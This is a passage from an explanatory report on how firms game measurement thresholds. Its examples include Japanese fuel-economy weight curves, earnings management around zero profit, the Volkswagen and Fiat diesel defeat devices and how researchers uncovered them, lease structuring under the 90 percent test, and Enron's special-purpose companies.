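Japan replaced the steps with a continuous curve in its new targets, which ICCT's *Japan 2030 Fuel Economy Standards* (2019) sets out. Increasing a car's weight from 1,510 to 1,520 kilograms lowers its target by less than 0.1 kilometres per litre on the curve, compared with 2.5 under the old steps. Adding 110 kilograms to reach 1,520 still lowers it by about 0.9. The curve removes the incentive to stop at a particular weight but keeps some of the incentive to add weight. If manufacturers did add weight in response, it would be harder to detect because their cars would not cluster at particular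 weights.

### The missing small losses

Company profits are a harder test of the method. *Earnings management to avoid earnings decreases and losses* (Burgstahler and Dichev, 1997) found that unusually few American companies report small losses and unusually many report small profits. The paper attributed this pattern to earnings management, meaning steps managers take to bring reported profit up to a target.

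Zero profit is not a legal limit, but companies that reach it may be rewarded by the people they deal with. According to Burgstahler and Chuk (2015), in *Do scaling and selection explain earnings discontinuities?*, employees may accept lower pay, suppliers and lenders may offer better terms, and shareholders may value the company more highly. The gap is therefore evidence about how people respond to a conspicuous number, not about regulation.

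Durtschi and Easton (2005), in *Earnings Management?*, argued that researchers may have created the gap themselves. To compare companies of different sizes, researchers usually divide profit by market value. Suppose one company earns 1 cent a share and its shares trade at $4, while another loses 1 cent a share and its shares trade at $1. Dividing by the share price gives a profit of 0.25 percent and a loss of 1 percent. The division moves the small loss farther from zero than the small profit, which opens a gap that no manager intended. A sample that omits more companies with small losses than with small profits would have a similar effect. When Durtschi and Easton plotted profit in dollars or per share, the gap at zero disappeared.

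Burgstahler and Chuk replied that this way of plotting hides the gap. Durtschi and Easton had sorted profits into bins $100,000 wide for companies of every size. Companies worth $2 billion can cover far larger shortfalls, so their missing losses are spread over many bins and no single bin looks empty. For a company worth $7.5 million, $100,000 may be more than managers can cover, so most losses in the first bin below zero stay there. The smallest companies also dominated the bins near zero.

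Burgstahler and Chuk sorted about 150,000 annual results from 1990 to 2009 into four groups by company size. They used unscaled dollar profits, with bins ranging from $20,000 wide for the smallest companies to $2.5 million wide for the largest. The three groups of larger companies showed a clear gap. The result for the smallest companies was inconclusive because their profits peak just above zero anyway.

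A critic could object that these bin widths assume part of what they are meant to prove, namely that larger companies can adjust their profits by more. Degiannakis and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by using a test that needs no bin width, and its results also pointed to earnings management. *The shapes of scaled earnings histograms are not due to scaling* used earnings per share and compared matched pairs of companies to address sample selection.

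Comparisons across years and profit measures provide further evidence. Burgstahler and Chuk cite work by Gilliam and colleagues, who found that the gap disappeared after 2002, when the Sarbanes-Oxley Act tightened the rules on American company reporting. No change in scaling or sample selection explains this. Several other researchers found no gap in closely related profit figures that managers had little reason to adjust, although scaling and selection affected those figures equally. These figures serve as a comparison group, like the untaxed light trucks in the American car data. Earnings per share also cluster at multiples of 10 cents, and differences between profitable and loss-making companies cannot explain that pattern.

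Durtschi and Easton were right that a gap alone does not prove earnings management, but their alternative causes do not explain the rest of this evidence. Managers' efforts to avoid a loss are the better explanation.

### Real, reported or fraudulent

A manager who expects a loss of $50,000 can postpone repairs, which changes what the company spends. The manager can also lower the estimate of how many customers will fail to pay, which changes only the accounts and may be defensible, or invent a sale, which is fraud. All three put the company's reported profit in the same bin just above zero, so the distribution of profits can't show which method was used. Roychowdhury's *Earnings management through real activities manipulation* therefore examines companies' operations separately, and finds signs that some of those with small profits had changed how they ran the business.

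The American fuel-economy data have the same limitation, because they don't show how a car reached its rating. A car could get to 14.5 mpg with a lighter body panel, a gearbox that skips gears or software that detects the test, and the tax records would be identical. Japan is a clearer case because the clustering is in weight itself, and extra weight does harm wherever the car is driven.

An excess of products just inside a threshold also does not show which firms adjusted their products to get there. Of the 150 American models just on the favourable side of a notch, about 125 would probably have been there without the tax.

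The method also needs many products. Sixty percent of 249 cars on the favourable side is strong evidence, but with ten cars the same share is only six, and chance alone would put six or more there over a third of the time. This matters for leases written to stay under a percentage test, because companies may not publish the figures, and for AI models near a compute threshold, because there are few of them.

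With good enough data, bunching can show that firms responded to a threshold and roughly how many products they changed, but not whether the harm fell.

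## Road tests and software analysis: how diesel cars passed the laboratory test

Researchers can check whether the harm from diesel cars fell too by measuring the exhaust in the official laboratory test and again on the road. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports that European researchers who did this found that diesel cars on the road emitted on average four to seven times the legal limit for nitrogen oxides, a group of gases that damage the lungs and help form smog. The cars had met three successive European standards, under which the limit fell from 0.50 to 0.18 grams per kilometre. The researchers concluded that tighter limits had not necessarily reduced emissions on the road by the same amount.

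Goodhart's law predicts this pattern, but the measurements did not show what caused it. Manufacturers might have tuned their engines for the test conditions, or their cars might have detected the test.

### The laboratory test and the diesel trade-off

As in the fuel economy test, the car runs on rollers while the driver follows a profile that sets the speed for every second. The main American city test, FTP-75, starts with a cold engine and covers 17.8 kilometres in 1,877 seconds, an average of 34 kilometres an hour. Regulators publish the profile and the other conditions so that any laboratory can repeat the test. Manufacturers therefore know in advance exactly what the car will do.

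They also had a reason to use that knowledge. A petrol engine mixes fuel and air before a spark ignites them. A diesel engine injects fuel into hot compressed air, where it mixes unevenly, so the engine produces soot as well as nitrogen oxides. *How They Did It* (Contag, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes the main emission controls and their drawbacks.

| Control | How it works | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
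| Exhaust gas recirculation | Feeds some exhaust back into the engine, which lowers nitrogen oxides | More soot |
| Storage catalyst | Traps nitrogen oxides for 30 to 300 seconds, then needs 2 to 10 seconds of extra fuel to clear | Higher fuel use and more soot |
| Urea injection | Adds urea to the exhaust to break down nitrogen oxides | Complex, and someone has to refill the tank |
| Particulate filter | Traps soot and burns it off about every 500 kilometres | Extra load on the engine, and wear on the filter |

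Cutting nitrogen oxides by recirculating more exhaust produces more soot, which fills the filter sooner. According to a complaint by New York's attorney general, which Contag and colleagues cite, Volkswagen's filter would have lasted 50,000 miles in normal use, but the company had to guarantee it for 120,000. Letting nitrogen oxides rise on the road would make the filter last longer. The American limit on nitrogen oxides was also especially hard to meet. At 0.07 grams per mile, or 0.043 grams per kilometre, it was about a quarter of the European limit of 0.18 grams per kilometre.

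### Three cars on Californian roads

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, wanted to know how European diesels performed in American driving. It hired engineers at West Virginia University, who had heard about the project in November 2012 from Horiba, a maker of emissions analysers. Slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) list a proposed budget of about $194,000 and an award of about $69,000.

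The engineers' report calls the three cars Vehicles A, B and C. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* identifies them as a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5. The two Volkswagens had the same 2.0-litre engine, but the Jetta had a storage catalyst and the Passat used urea injection. The BMW had a 3.0-litre engine and also used urea. The team rented the Jetta and the BMW and got the Passat from a private owner. A scan of each car's engine computer found no faults.

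Each car carried a portable emissions measurement system, which measures the concentration of pollutants in the exhaust and the exhaust's flow as the car drives. Multiplying the two gives the grams emitted each second, and dividing the total by the distance gives grams per kilometre. The instruments, gas bottles and two people added a little over 300 kilograms to each Volkswagen. To check the equipment, the team ran it alongside the instruments in California's certification laboratory. In the city test, the portable system measured 0.015 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre from the Passat and the laboratory instruments measured 0.018, so any error was tiny compared with the emissions the team found on the road.

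The five routes included a highway, three city centres and a climb of about 1,000 metres towards Mount Baldy. The table gives average emissions of nitrogen oxides as a multiple of the American limit, calculated from Thompson and colleagues' averages.

| Route | Jetta | Passat | BMW X5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, Los Angeles | 14 | 8 | 1.1 |
| Central Los Angeles | 23 | 19 | 1.6 |
| Mountain road | 35 | 16 | 9.5 |
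| Central San Diego | 34 | 16 | Not driven |
| Central San Francisco | Not driven | 19 | 1.2 |
| City test in the laboratory | 0.5 | 0.4 | Not tested |

The route through central Los Angeles is the most informative, because it closely follows the streets that the designers of the American city test used as their model. The Jetta emitted about 45 times as much there as in the laboratory, and the Passat about 50 times.

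A cold start can't explain the difference. Catalysts work poorly until they warm up, so a cold start raises emissions in the laboratory test, and the team began every road test with a warm engine. Fast driving doesn't explain the Passat's results either. US06, a more aggressive American laboratory test, has the same average speed as the highway route and much harder acceleration. The Passat's emissions were about 97 percent below the limit in that test but eight times the limit on the highway. The Jetta exceeded the limit in US06 by 58 percent, far less than on any of the road routes.

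The team also drove the Passat almost 4,000 kilometres, from Los Angeles to Seattle and back. Its nitrogen oxide emissions averaged six times the limit, but were below the limit on flat stretches with cruise control at 120 kilometres an hour. The hardware could evidently control these emissions in some ordinary driving.

Thompson and colleagues suggested that the Passat's catalyst might be too small, or that the car might be saving urea so that the owner could refill the tank less often. They did not accuse anyone of cheating, and they warned that their conclusions applied only to these three cars. They were right to be careful, because high emissions on a road do not by themselves prove that a car detects the test. The BMW, for example, stayed close to the limit on most routes but reached almost ten times the limit on the mountain road.

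### From the road tests to the notice of violation

After the team reported in May 2014, the EPA and the California Air Resources Board (CARB) began to investigate. Volkswagen recalled cars that December for a software update that it said would fix the problem. CARB tested updated cars and found that emissions on the road were still high. The two agencies then told Volkswagen that they would not approve its 2016 diesels until it explained the results.

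Volkswagen admitted to the defeat device on 3 September 2015, according to a letter from CARB (2015), and the EPA issued its notice of violation on 18 September. The notice lists the software's inputs, including steering position, speed, engine running time and air pressure, which, the EPA wrote, "precisely track the parameters of the federal test procedure". WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) confirmed that the two high emitters in the university's study were Volkswagens. According to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, all three generations of the 2.0-litre cars had a second set of engine settings meant to run only during certification tests.

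The EPA sent a second notice in November about cars with 3.0-litre engines. Volkswagen then told the agency that every 3.0-litre diesel it had sold in the United States since 2009 had a defeat device. The EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts the total for both engine sizes at about 590,000 vehicles. The 2.0-litre cars emitted up to 40 times the limit and the 3.0-litre cars up to nine times.

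### How the software recognised a test

The road tests revealed the emissions but not how the cars passed the laboratory test, which Contag and colleagues later found in the engine software. Volkswagen and Fiat used an engine computer made by the German supplier Bosch. The researchers collected copies of its software, called firmware images, from Volkswagen's website for repair shops and from forums for people who modify their cars. The same forums had Bosch documents describing what each part of the software did. "We found evidence of the fraud right there in public view," Kirill Levchenko, one of the researchers, said in UC San Diego's *Researchers find computer code that Volkswagen used to cheat emissions tests* (2017).

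Contag and colleagues divide a defeat device into a part that monitors the car for signs of a test and a part that changes how the engine runs. The monitor does not have to be accurate. Volkswagen's software started each trip in the clean test mode and left it only when something ruled out a test. The car used a little more fuel if the software mistook an ordinary trip for a test, but mistaking a test for an ordinary trip could have exposed the company.

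The software entered test mode if the coolant, fuel and oil temperatures and the air pressure were within set ranges when the engine started. In one software image for the Passat, the temperature ranges ran from −50 to 140 °C and the minimum air pressure was 795 hectopascals, roughly the pressure at an altitude of 2,000 metres, so almost any start would qualify.

Early versions left test mode after a set number of engine revolutions or a set time after the driver first pressed the accelerator far enough. From 2007 the software also compared the trip with known tests. It recorded t, the time since the car first passed a certain speed, and d, the distance covered. For each test profile it stored two curves, which gave the shortest and longest distance that fitted the profile at each moment. A trip still matched a profile as long as

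lower(t) ≤ d ≤ upper(t)

A car in the American city test covers about 5.8 kilometres in the first 505 seconds. A car that has covered only 3 kilometres in slow traffic in that time, or 12 kilometres on a motorway, no longer fits the test's profile of distance over time. Once a trip left a profile, the software discarded that profile until the car was next started. When it had discarded every profile, the car switched to its road settings.

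The number of profiles rose from five to seven and later to ten. Some followed a single test closely, but the last three were looser, and one of them matched ten known tests. A loose profile also matches more ordinary trips, so Volkswagen added a steering check to these three. Nobody needs to steer a car on rollers, so the software discarded the profile if the driver turned the wheel more than 20 degrees from the centre for over a second. Contag and colleagues found this check in four software images, apparently released in December 2014, when California was already investigating.

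In its documents, Bosch called the test signal the "acoustic condition", as if it controlled engine noise. The signal selected between two sets of values for fuel injection and, in many cars, for exhaust recirculation. In the documents from 2005 and 2006, it affected only injection and fuel pressure. By 2009 it affected about ten parts of the engine control system.

### Fiat's timer

The diesel Fiat 500X had a much simpler arrangement. Its storage catalyst needed regular clearing, and the software had two programs for requesting it. Bosch's documents label them "homologation cycle", meaning the official approval test, and "real driving". The homologation program could start clearing the catalyst only during the first 1,600 seconds (about 27 minutes) after the engine started. It also stopped once the car had burned 1.3 litres of fuel. After that, only the real-driving program could clear the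 catalyst, and it did so less often, which reduced fuel use and soot but increased nitrogen oxide emissions.

The European test of the time lasted 1,180 seconds, seven minutes less than the timer. The timer would have run out before the end of the longer American test, but the researchers were examining a car sold in Europe.

Fiat Chrysler had said in February 2016 that its diesels had no mechanism to detect a laboratory test, and that they met the limits in the only test European law prescribed. A timer is arguably consistent with both statements, because it does not detect the laboratory and works the same way on a long family drive as it would in a long test. As of 2017 the company had not acknowledged a defeat device in the 500X.

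### How many cars, and what the code cannot prove

Contag and colleagues wrote a program called CurveDiff to search for Volkswagen's device in other firmware images. It looks for places where the car's software checks whether a value lies between two curves at the same moment. It then extracts the curves and compares them with published tests. Analyzing an image takes less than two minutes on average, while a laboratory test of a car takes at least a hundred times as long.

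The program successfully analysed 924 of 963 Volkswagen Group images, though the paper's introduction gives 926. It found 406 potential defeat devices. In 73 of these, Volkswagen had set every profile to values that no trip could match. The other 333 images had at least one active profile. Some images dated from 2016, the year after the EPA's notice.

The researchers collected whatever images they could find, so 44 percent is not an estimate of the share of Volkswagen cars with the device. They matched images to models through online spare-parts catalogues, which can be wrong. They got Bosch's documents from enthusiasts rather than from Bosch, so they could not be certain the documents were authentic, although key parts matched the code. Some profiles matched no test they knew. Reading code also does not measure emissions. At least 268 images allowed the test signal to affect exhaust recirculation,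 and in 247 of them the signal selected different settings.

CurveDiff finds only devices that compare time with distance. It would miss Fiat's timer, or a device that recognised a test by temperature or engine load. A manufacturer that knew how the program worked could design a device to avoid detection.

The evidence on who was responsible is also incomplete. Contag and colleagues found strong evidence that Bosch wrote both devices and that the carmakers switched them on by entering their own values. The researchers found no sign that carmakers wrote any of the code. The files do not record who asked for the function or who approved it.

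### What the law counts as a defeat device

American regulations define a defeat device by its effect. A component or program qualifies if it makes the emission controls less effective in conditions that drivers can expect to meet in normal use. The definition has four exceptions:

- The official test substantially includes those conditions.
- The vehicle needs the device for protection against damage or an accident.
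- The device does no more than starting the engine requires.
- The device applies only to emergency vehicles.

European rules define the term in much the same way. Neither definition requires the device to detect a test or its maker to intend to deceive. Volkswagen's software matched test profiles, which was strong evidence of fraud, but a device that reacted to ordinary conditions, such as the weather, could also be illegal.

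From 1991 to 1995, General Motors dealt with stalling in some of its Cadillacs by enriching the fuel mixture whenever the air conditioning was on. The richer mixture pushed carbon monoxide above the limit, but the official test did not detect this because it ran with the air conditioning off. Although General Motors had an engineering reason for the change, it still paid an $11 million fine and had to recall the cars. The United States has since added a laboratory test at 35 °C with the air conditioning running.

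### Cold weather and the engine-protection exception

The exception for protecting the engine has caused the longest dispute in Europe. Many diesels reduce exhaust recirculation when the air outside is cold or very hot, a practice known as a thermal window. The old European laboratory test ran at 20 to 30 °C, where the controls worked fully. Manufacturers argued that recirculating exhaust in cold weather leaves deposits that clog valves and eventually damage the engine. They also pointed out that the cars respond to temperature the same way in the laboratory and on the road.

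The European Court of Justice rejected most of this defence. In December 2020 it ruled that preventing clogging and ageing does not justify a defeat device, because the exception covers only sudden damage that makes driving dangerous. In July 2022 it ruled that software that kept exhaust recirculation fully effective only between 15 and 33 °C was itself a defeat device. Volkswagen had installed this software to remove its original defeat device, and the German vehicle authority had approved it. The court added that a manufacturer cannot rely on the exception if such a thermal window would reduce the controls for most of the year, since the exception would then apply more often than the rule.

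Under these rulings, more forms of test optimisation count as defeat devices than manufacturers had assumed. Tuning an engine for the test's temperatures is unlawful if the emission controls weaken at other temperatures without a safety reason, even if no software detects the test.

### What the manufacturers paid

In June 2016 Volkswagen agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion to settle U.S. claims over its 2.0-litre cars, and in December it agreed to recall 83,000 cars with 3.0-litre engines, according to EPA's *Announcements for Volkswagen Violations*. If the other 507,000 or so of the 590,000 vehicles had 2.0-litre engines, the first settlement came to about $29,000 a car, more than a new diesel Jetta cost. Much of that money was for buying cars back. In January 2017 the company also agreed to pay $2.8 billion in criminal penalties and $1.5 billion in civil penalties, according to the Justice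 Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. It pleaded guilty to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing goods using false statements, according to the department's *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty in Connection with Conspiracy to Cheat U.S. Emissions*.

Becker's model gives a rough idea of how unlikely detection must have seemed. If honest compliance would have cost an extra $1,000 a car (an invented figure), then with $29,000 a car at stake, cheating would have been worthwhile only if the chance of getting caught was below about 3.5 percent. Those involved may have thought the risk acceptable, since official tests could not reveal the device, American regulators did not require road tests of cars, and General Motors had paid only $11 million.

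Penalties for individuals came more slowly. In 2017, American courts sentenced a Volkswagen engineer to 40 months in prison and a manager to seven years. In May 2025, a court in Brunswick, Germany, convicted four more former managers and engineers of fraud and sentenced two of them to prison.

Other companies also paid. Daimler agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement with American authorities in 2020. Fiat Chrysler's American arm pleaded guilty in 2022 over diesel Jeeps and Ram pickups. The engine maker Cummins agreed in December 2023 to pay $1.675 billion, the largest civil penalty in the history of the Clean Air Act.

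European car owners have relied mostly on private lawsuits. In May 2020, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that a buyer could return a Volkswagen for the purchase price minus an amount for use. In cases about thermal windows, buyers usually cannot prove deliberate deception. After the European Court of Justice ruled that manufacturers can owe buyers compensation even for negligence, the German court set compensation in these cases at 5 to 15 percent of the price in June 2023.

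In England, the High Court ruled in April 2020 that Volkswagen's software was a defeat device, and in May 2022 the company settled with about 91,000 owners for £193 million without admitting liability. A later case involved about 1.6 million claimants and more than a dozen manufacturers. In October 2025, the High Court began a trial of sample vehicles from Mercedes, Ford, Nissan, Renault, Peugeot and Citroën. The manufacturers denied using unlawful devices, and much of the argument was about whether emissions controls that vary with temperature and other conditions fall within the engine-protection exception.

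### The lawful gap in fuel figures

Manufacturers can also improve a test result without weakening any emission control. Under the European fuel test that applied until 2017, they could fully charge the battery beforehand, so the engine used no fuel to recharge it. They could test a light version of the model and use the tolerances for temperature and tyre pressure. They could also declare a figure up to 4 percent below the measured one. Regulators knew about these practices, and the procedure left room for them, but opinions differ on where optimisation ends. Contag and colleagues put over-inflating the tyres for a test in the same category as Fiat's timer.

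The gap between official and actual fuel use grew over time. The ICCT compared official figures with records from drivers, leasing companies and fuel cards, and found that European cars used about 8 percent more fuel than their official figures in 2001 and about 39 percent more in 2017. Over the same period, the official carbon dioxide emissions of the average new car fell from about 170 to 119 grams per kilometre, or 30 percent. Adding 8 percent to the earlier figure and 39 percent to the later one gives about 184 and 165 grams, a fall of only 10 percent, or about a third of the official improvement. This is close to a direct measurement of Goodhart's law, although some of the gap may come from changes in traffic and air conditioning use.

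Laboratory results can be fairly close to results on the road. Since 2008 the American fuel economy label has drawn on five laboratory tests, including ones for fast driving, hot weather and cold weather. The same Jetta that emitted up to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides averaged 45 mpg on the highway route, compared with 39 on its label, and 30 mpg in cities, compared with 29. The Passat beat its label on the highway and fell about 3 mpg short in cities.

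### Who gains from optimisation

Reynaert and Sallee (2021), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, used fuel-card records from Dutch drivers to show that the gap between official and actual fuel consumption widened sharply as European governments tightened carbon dioxide policy. They then simulated the effects on buyers and found that exaggerated fuel figures often do not hurt them.

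Optimising a car for the test may lead buyers to choose the wrong car, because they expect fuel savings that never arrive. But it also spares the manufacturer the cost of real improvements, and competition pushes the manufacturer to pass some of that saving on as a lower price. Suppose real compliance would add €1,000 to a car's price and save the buyer €600 in fuel. If the manufacturer instead optimises the car for the test, at almost no cost, the buyer pays €1,000 less, loses the €600 fuel saving and is €400 better off. A misleading rating reduces this gain only to the extent that it leads the buyer to a worse choice.

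Reynaert and Sallee found, across a wide range of assumptions, that buyers misled by the ratings still gained overall, because lower prices outweighed the harm from their bad choices. The result depends on manufacturers passing their savings on to buyers, and it covers only the people who buy the cars. The policy was meant to reduce harm to everyone else, who still bear the extra emissions. Because buyers can gain even when they are misled, regulators cannot count on them to complain.

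### Plug-in hybrids

The gap is now widest for plug-in hybrids, which can run on a battery charged from the mains or on a petrol or diesel engine. Their official figure depends on an assumption about how much of the distance drivers cover on the battery:

official emissions = s × battery-mode emissions + (1 − s) × engine-mode emissions

Here s is the assumed electric share, which rises with the car's electric range. Transport & Environment, a campaign group, analysed data from fuel meters in about 800,000 European cars and reported in 2025 that the official share averaged 84 percent and the real share 27 percent. A car that emits nothing in battery mode and 150 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre in engine mode would have an official figure of 24 grams per kilometre at the 84 percent share, but would emit about 110 grams at the 27 percent share.

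The European Commission found that plug-in hybrids registered in 2021 emitted on average 3.5 times their official emissions figure. Petrol and diesel cars registered that year, which had gone through a newer, more realistic laboratory test, exceeded their official figures by only about 20 percent. Transport & Environment estimated that plug-in hybrids registered in 2023 emitted 4.9 times their official figure. The official figures for plug-in hybrids had fallen as batteries grew, while their emissions on the road had barely changed.

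This can happen without software that recognises a test. Many owners seldom charge their cars, and in some models the engine starts even in electric mode when the driver accelerates hard or turns on the heating. The manufacturer still benefits, because the official figure counts towards its carbon dioxide target for all the cars it sells. A larger battery lowers that figure even if the owner never plugs the car in.

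## Case files: leases, off-balance-sheet companies and loans built around percentage tests

Most leases and loans are private contracts, so outsiders can rarely count how many fall just inside a threshold. The best evidence comes from investigators with access to a company's internal documents. Their case files can show why managers chose a particular number, how the deal worked and who advised on it. But the files are a poor guide to how common the practice was, because investigators usually start work only after a company has failed.

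### Why companies want debt off the balance sheet

A balance sheet lists what a company owns and what it owes, and accountants call the difference equity. Lenders and investors compare debt with equity to judge how easily losses could ruin the company. A company with $1 million of debt and $1 million of equity has a debt-to-equity ratio of 1. If it borrows another $900,000 to buy a machine, the ratio rises to 1.9. If it gets the same machine under a contract that does not count as debt, the ratio stays at 1, although its payments may be almost the same.

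High debt can also lower a company's credit rating, which is especially expensive for a bank. *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (Valukas, 2010) quotes a June 2008 email in which an executive at the investment bank Lehman Brothers estimated that losing one grade would require $1.7 billion in extra collateral, and losing two would require $3.4 billion. Lehman failed that September, and Valukas was the examiner in its bankruptcy.

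### Leases and the 90 percent test

In 1976 the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes American accounting standards, divided leases into two classes. With a capital lease, the company using the asset recorded it as if it had bought the asset with borrowed money. With an operating lease, it recorded only the rent for each period and disclosed its future payments in the notes to the accounts. A lease was a capital lease if it met any one of four tests:

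- The company would own the asset by the end of the lease.
- The company could buy the asset at the end for well below its expected value.
- The lease ran for at least 75 percent of the asset's expected economic life.
- The present value of the minimum payments was at least 90 percent of the asset's value.

Present value is what future payments are worth today, after allowing for interest. Suppose a machine costs $1,000,000 and should last ten years. A company leases it for seven years, or 70 percent of its life, so the lease stays under the 75 percent line. If the company pays at the end of each year and the interest rate is 8 percent, then

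present value = annual payment × (1 − 1.08⁻⁷) / 0.08 = annual payment × 5.206

| | Lease A | Lease B |
|---|---|---|
| Annual payment | $172,673 | $172,865 |
| Present value of payments | $899,000 | $900,000 |
| Share of the machine's value | 89.9% | 90% |
| Class | Operating | Capital |
| Lease debt on the balance sheet | $0 | $900,000 |
| Debt-to-equity ratio, with $1 million of other debt and $1 million of equity | 1.0 | 1.9 |

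Lease B costs only $192 a year more than Lease A but adds $900,000 to the company's reported debt. The company could get Lease B below the threshold without changing the payments if its accountants had a defensible reason to use a higher interest rate. Present value falls as the rate rises, and at 8.1 percent the same payments are worth about $896,900.

Many companies began restructuring their leases as soon as the FASB issued its lease accounting standard, according to a study that SEC staff published in June 2005. Lawyers, banks, accountants and insurers helped them, and the staff wrote that lease structuring had become "an industry unto itself". The staff also pointed out that under the standard, a one-month lease and a ten-year lease of the same building could both be operating leases, with little or no effect on the balance sheet.

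### Synthetic leases

A synthetic lease is a contract that counts as an operating lease in a company's accounts and as a loan for income tax. The company using the asset reports no debt on its balance sheet but deducts interest and depreciation from its taxable income, as an owner would. FindLaw's *The Synthetic Lease*, a lawyer's practice guide from about 1999, explains how to write one.

The financiers often set up a separate company to own the asset. Equity investors put in 3 percent of the cost, and the company borrows the rest. The user pays the rent, taxes, insurance and repairs. When the lease ends, the user can buy the asset at a price agreed at the start, which repays the financiers in full. A user that does not buy must help sell the asset and make a large final payment.

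The 90 percent test limits the size of that payment. If the asset is a $10 million building, the rent and the final payment together must be worth less than $9 million, so the lawyers cap them at 89.9 percent, or $8.99 million. The financiers carry the risk on the other 10.1 percent, or $1.01 million. They could lose that money if the user handed back a worthless building, but the guide advises making the return so costly that "no lessee in its right mind" would do it. The financiers therefore assessed the deal as they would any corporate loan, by the user's credit rather than the building's value.

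By 1999 users' accountants had begun to count other obligations, such as insurance and maintenance, towards the 90 percent, which pushed the final payment well below 89.9 percent. Major accounting firms also applied the rules inconsistently. In February of that year, the FASB told the leasing industry's trade association that almost all of the board's members and staff agreed that the lease standard "doesn't work". The FASB kept the standard for many more years, although a tighter rule on special-purpose companies later forced many users to unwind their synthetic leases.

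Structuring can also be bad for the company that does it. Dan Sholem, a leasing adviser, told CFO magazine in 2005 that companies preoccupied with the accounting sometimes pay more to lease an asset than it would have cost to buy. To pass the tests, a company has to give up any right to buy the asset cheaply when the lease ends, and it may still need the asset then.

### The SEC staff's estimate of missing lease debt

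Congress ordered the 2005 study after the energy company Enron collapsed. The SEC staff examined the filings of the 100 largest listed companies and 100 others chosen at random, then extrapolated to about 10,100 companies.

| | 100 largest | 100 random | Estimate for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies reporting operating leases | 91% | 63% | 63% |
| Companies reporting capital leases | 39% | 22% | 22% |
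| Future payments on operating leases | $195.5 billion | $10.5 billion | $1,252 billion |
| Future payments on capital leases | $15.8 billion | $0.3 billion | $45 billion |

The estimate of about $1.25 trillion in unrecorded commitments became the study's best-known figure, but it is rough. More than four-fifths of it comes from multiplying the $10.5 billion at the randomly chosen companies by about a hundred, so a few companies with unusually large leases could have distorted it. It also adds up future payments without discounting them. The staff noted that, at 8 percent interest, equal payments over five years are worth about 80 percent of their total and payments over ten years about 67 percent. On that basis, the missing debt was roughly $840 billion to $1 trillion.

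The figure also does not measure structuring, because many operating leases were ordinary rentals. Casual Male, a clothing chain, owed $150 million in future payments on operating leases, more than its $124 million of long-term debt. Shop rentals are the kind of contract the FASB had in mind for operating leases.

The staff concluded that lease terms cluster where they "approach, but do not cross" the thresholds. This was their own judgement, which they did not test with a count. Their lease data came from tables of future payments, which do not show each lease's share of the asset's value or life. The conclusion is still credible, since a published guide told lawyers to aim for 89.9 percent and the leasing trade association listed "balance-sheet management" second among ten benefits of leasing. But the study does not show how many leases fell between, say, 85 and 90 percent, or how many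 would have been there without the rule.

The staff also said that critics would probably think much better of the standard if companies still wrote leases the way they did when the FASB debated it. This is close to Goodhart's law, because the tests may have separated purchases from rentals reasonably well until companies began writing leases to get around them.

The leasing industry replied that investors could find the commitments in the notes. Michael Fleming, president of the trade association, told CFO that no investors were complaining of being misled. Charles Mulford, an accounting professor, answered that even commercial lenders misjudged the amounts. The notes gave payments for each of the next five years and a single total for all later years, so readers had to guess the timing of the later payments and the interest rate. Mulford is right that the notes were a poor substitute for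 a reported debt, but a company that disclosed its leases this way was far more open with investors than Enron or Lehman.

### Enron and the 3 percent convention

Enron was the world's seventh-largest corporation by revenue before it filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. It kept debt off its balance sheet with special-purpose companies, which exist only to hold certain assets or carry out a particular deal. A parent normally has to consolidate a company it controls, which means adding that company's assets and debts to its own. American accountants accepted an exception if an independent owner controlled the special-purpose company and invested equity worth at least 3 percent of its assets, and if that money stayed at risk throughout.

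Suppose a special-purpose company buys $100 million of assets from Enron. If an independent owner invests $3 million and the company borrows the other $97 million, Enron reports none of the borrowing, but if the owner invests only $2.9 million, Enron reports all of it. The control condition was often weak too. The SEC staff explained that the founders usually fixed the company's activities at the outset, so an outsider with all the votes could change nothing important.

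Neal Batson, the examiner in Enron's bankruptcy, calculated that without these structures and other aggressive accounting, Enron's debt for 2000 would have been $22.1 billion instead of the $10.2 billion it reported. On 19 November 2001, Enron published accounts showing about $13 billion of debt and told its bankers the same day that it owed about $38 billion. About $14 billion of the difference came from deals with special-purpose companies.

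Some of Enron's off-balance-sheet companies were lawful. From 1993 to 1996, Enron and CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, jointly controlled a $500 million investment partnership called JEDI. Because control was shared, Enron did not have to include JEDI's debt on its own balance sheet. *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002), written by a special committee of Enron's board, describes what happened when Enron bought out CalPERS in 1997 and needed a new partner.

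Enron helped one of its employees, Michael Kopper, set up a company called Chewco to buy the CalPERS share. They could not find an outsider to supply the 3 percent, so they financed the purchase almost entirely with debt, and Kopper put in $125,000. Chewco therefore failed the test from the start, and because JEDI's treatment depended on Chewco, Enron should have consolidated both. It did so only in November 2001, when it corrected its accounts back to 1997.

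### The Rhythms hedge

Enron's corrections also covered a company it had used for a supposed hedge. Enron owned shares in Rhythms NetConnections, an internet provider, that had risen about thirtyfold in value. It reported the rise as profit, so it would have had to report a fall as a loss, but an agreement prevented it from selling the shares. For a genuine hedge, Enron would have had to pay an outsider to bear that loss, and an outsider would have charged far too much or refused.

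In June 1999 Enron instead gave its own shares to a special-purpose company, which promised to compensate Enron if Rhythms shares fell. The outside equity came from LJM1, a partnership run by Andrew Fastow, Enron's chief financial officer. If the Rhythms shares lost $100 million, the special-purpose company would owe Enron that amount. Enron would record a gain that cancelled the loss, although it would be paid mostly in the shares it had given the company. If Enron's share price also halved, the company might be unable to pay.

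Enron recorded $95 million of after-tax income from this arrangement in 1999. In 2001 Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, concluded that the special-purpose company had also failed the 3 percent test. Andersen's chief executive told Congress that the firm had been wrong to approve it. The table gives the combined corrections for Chewco and the Rhythms company.

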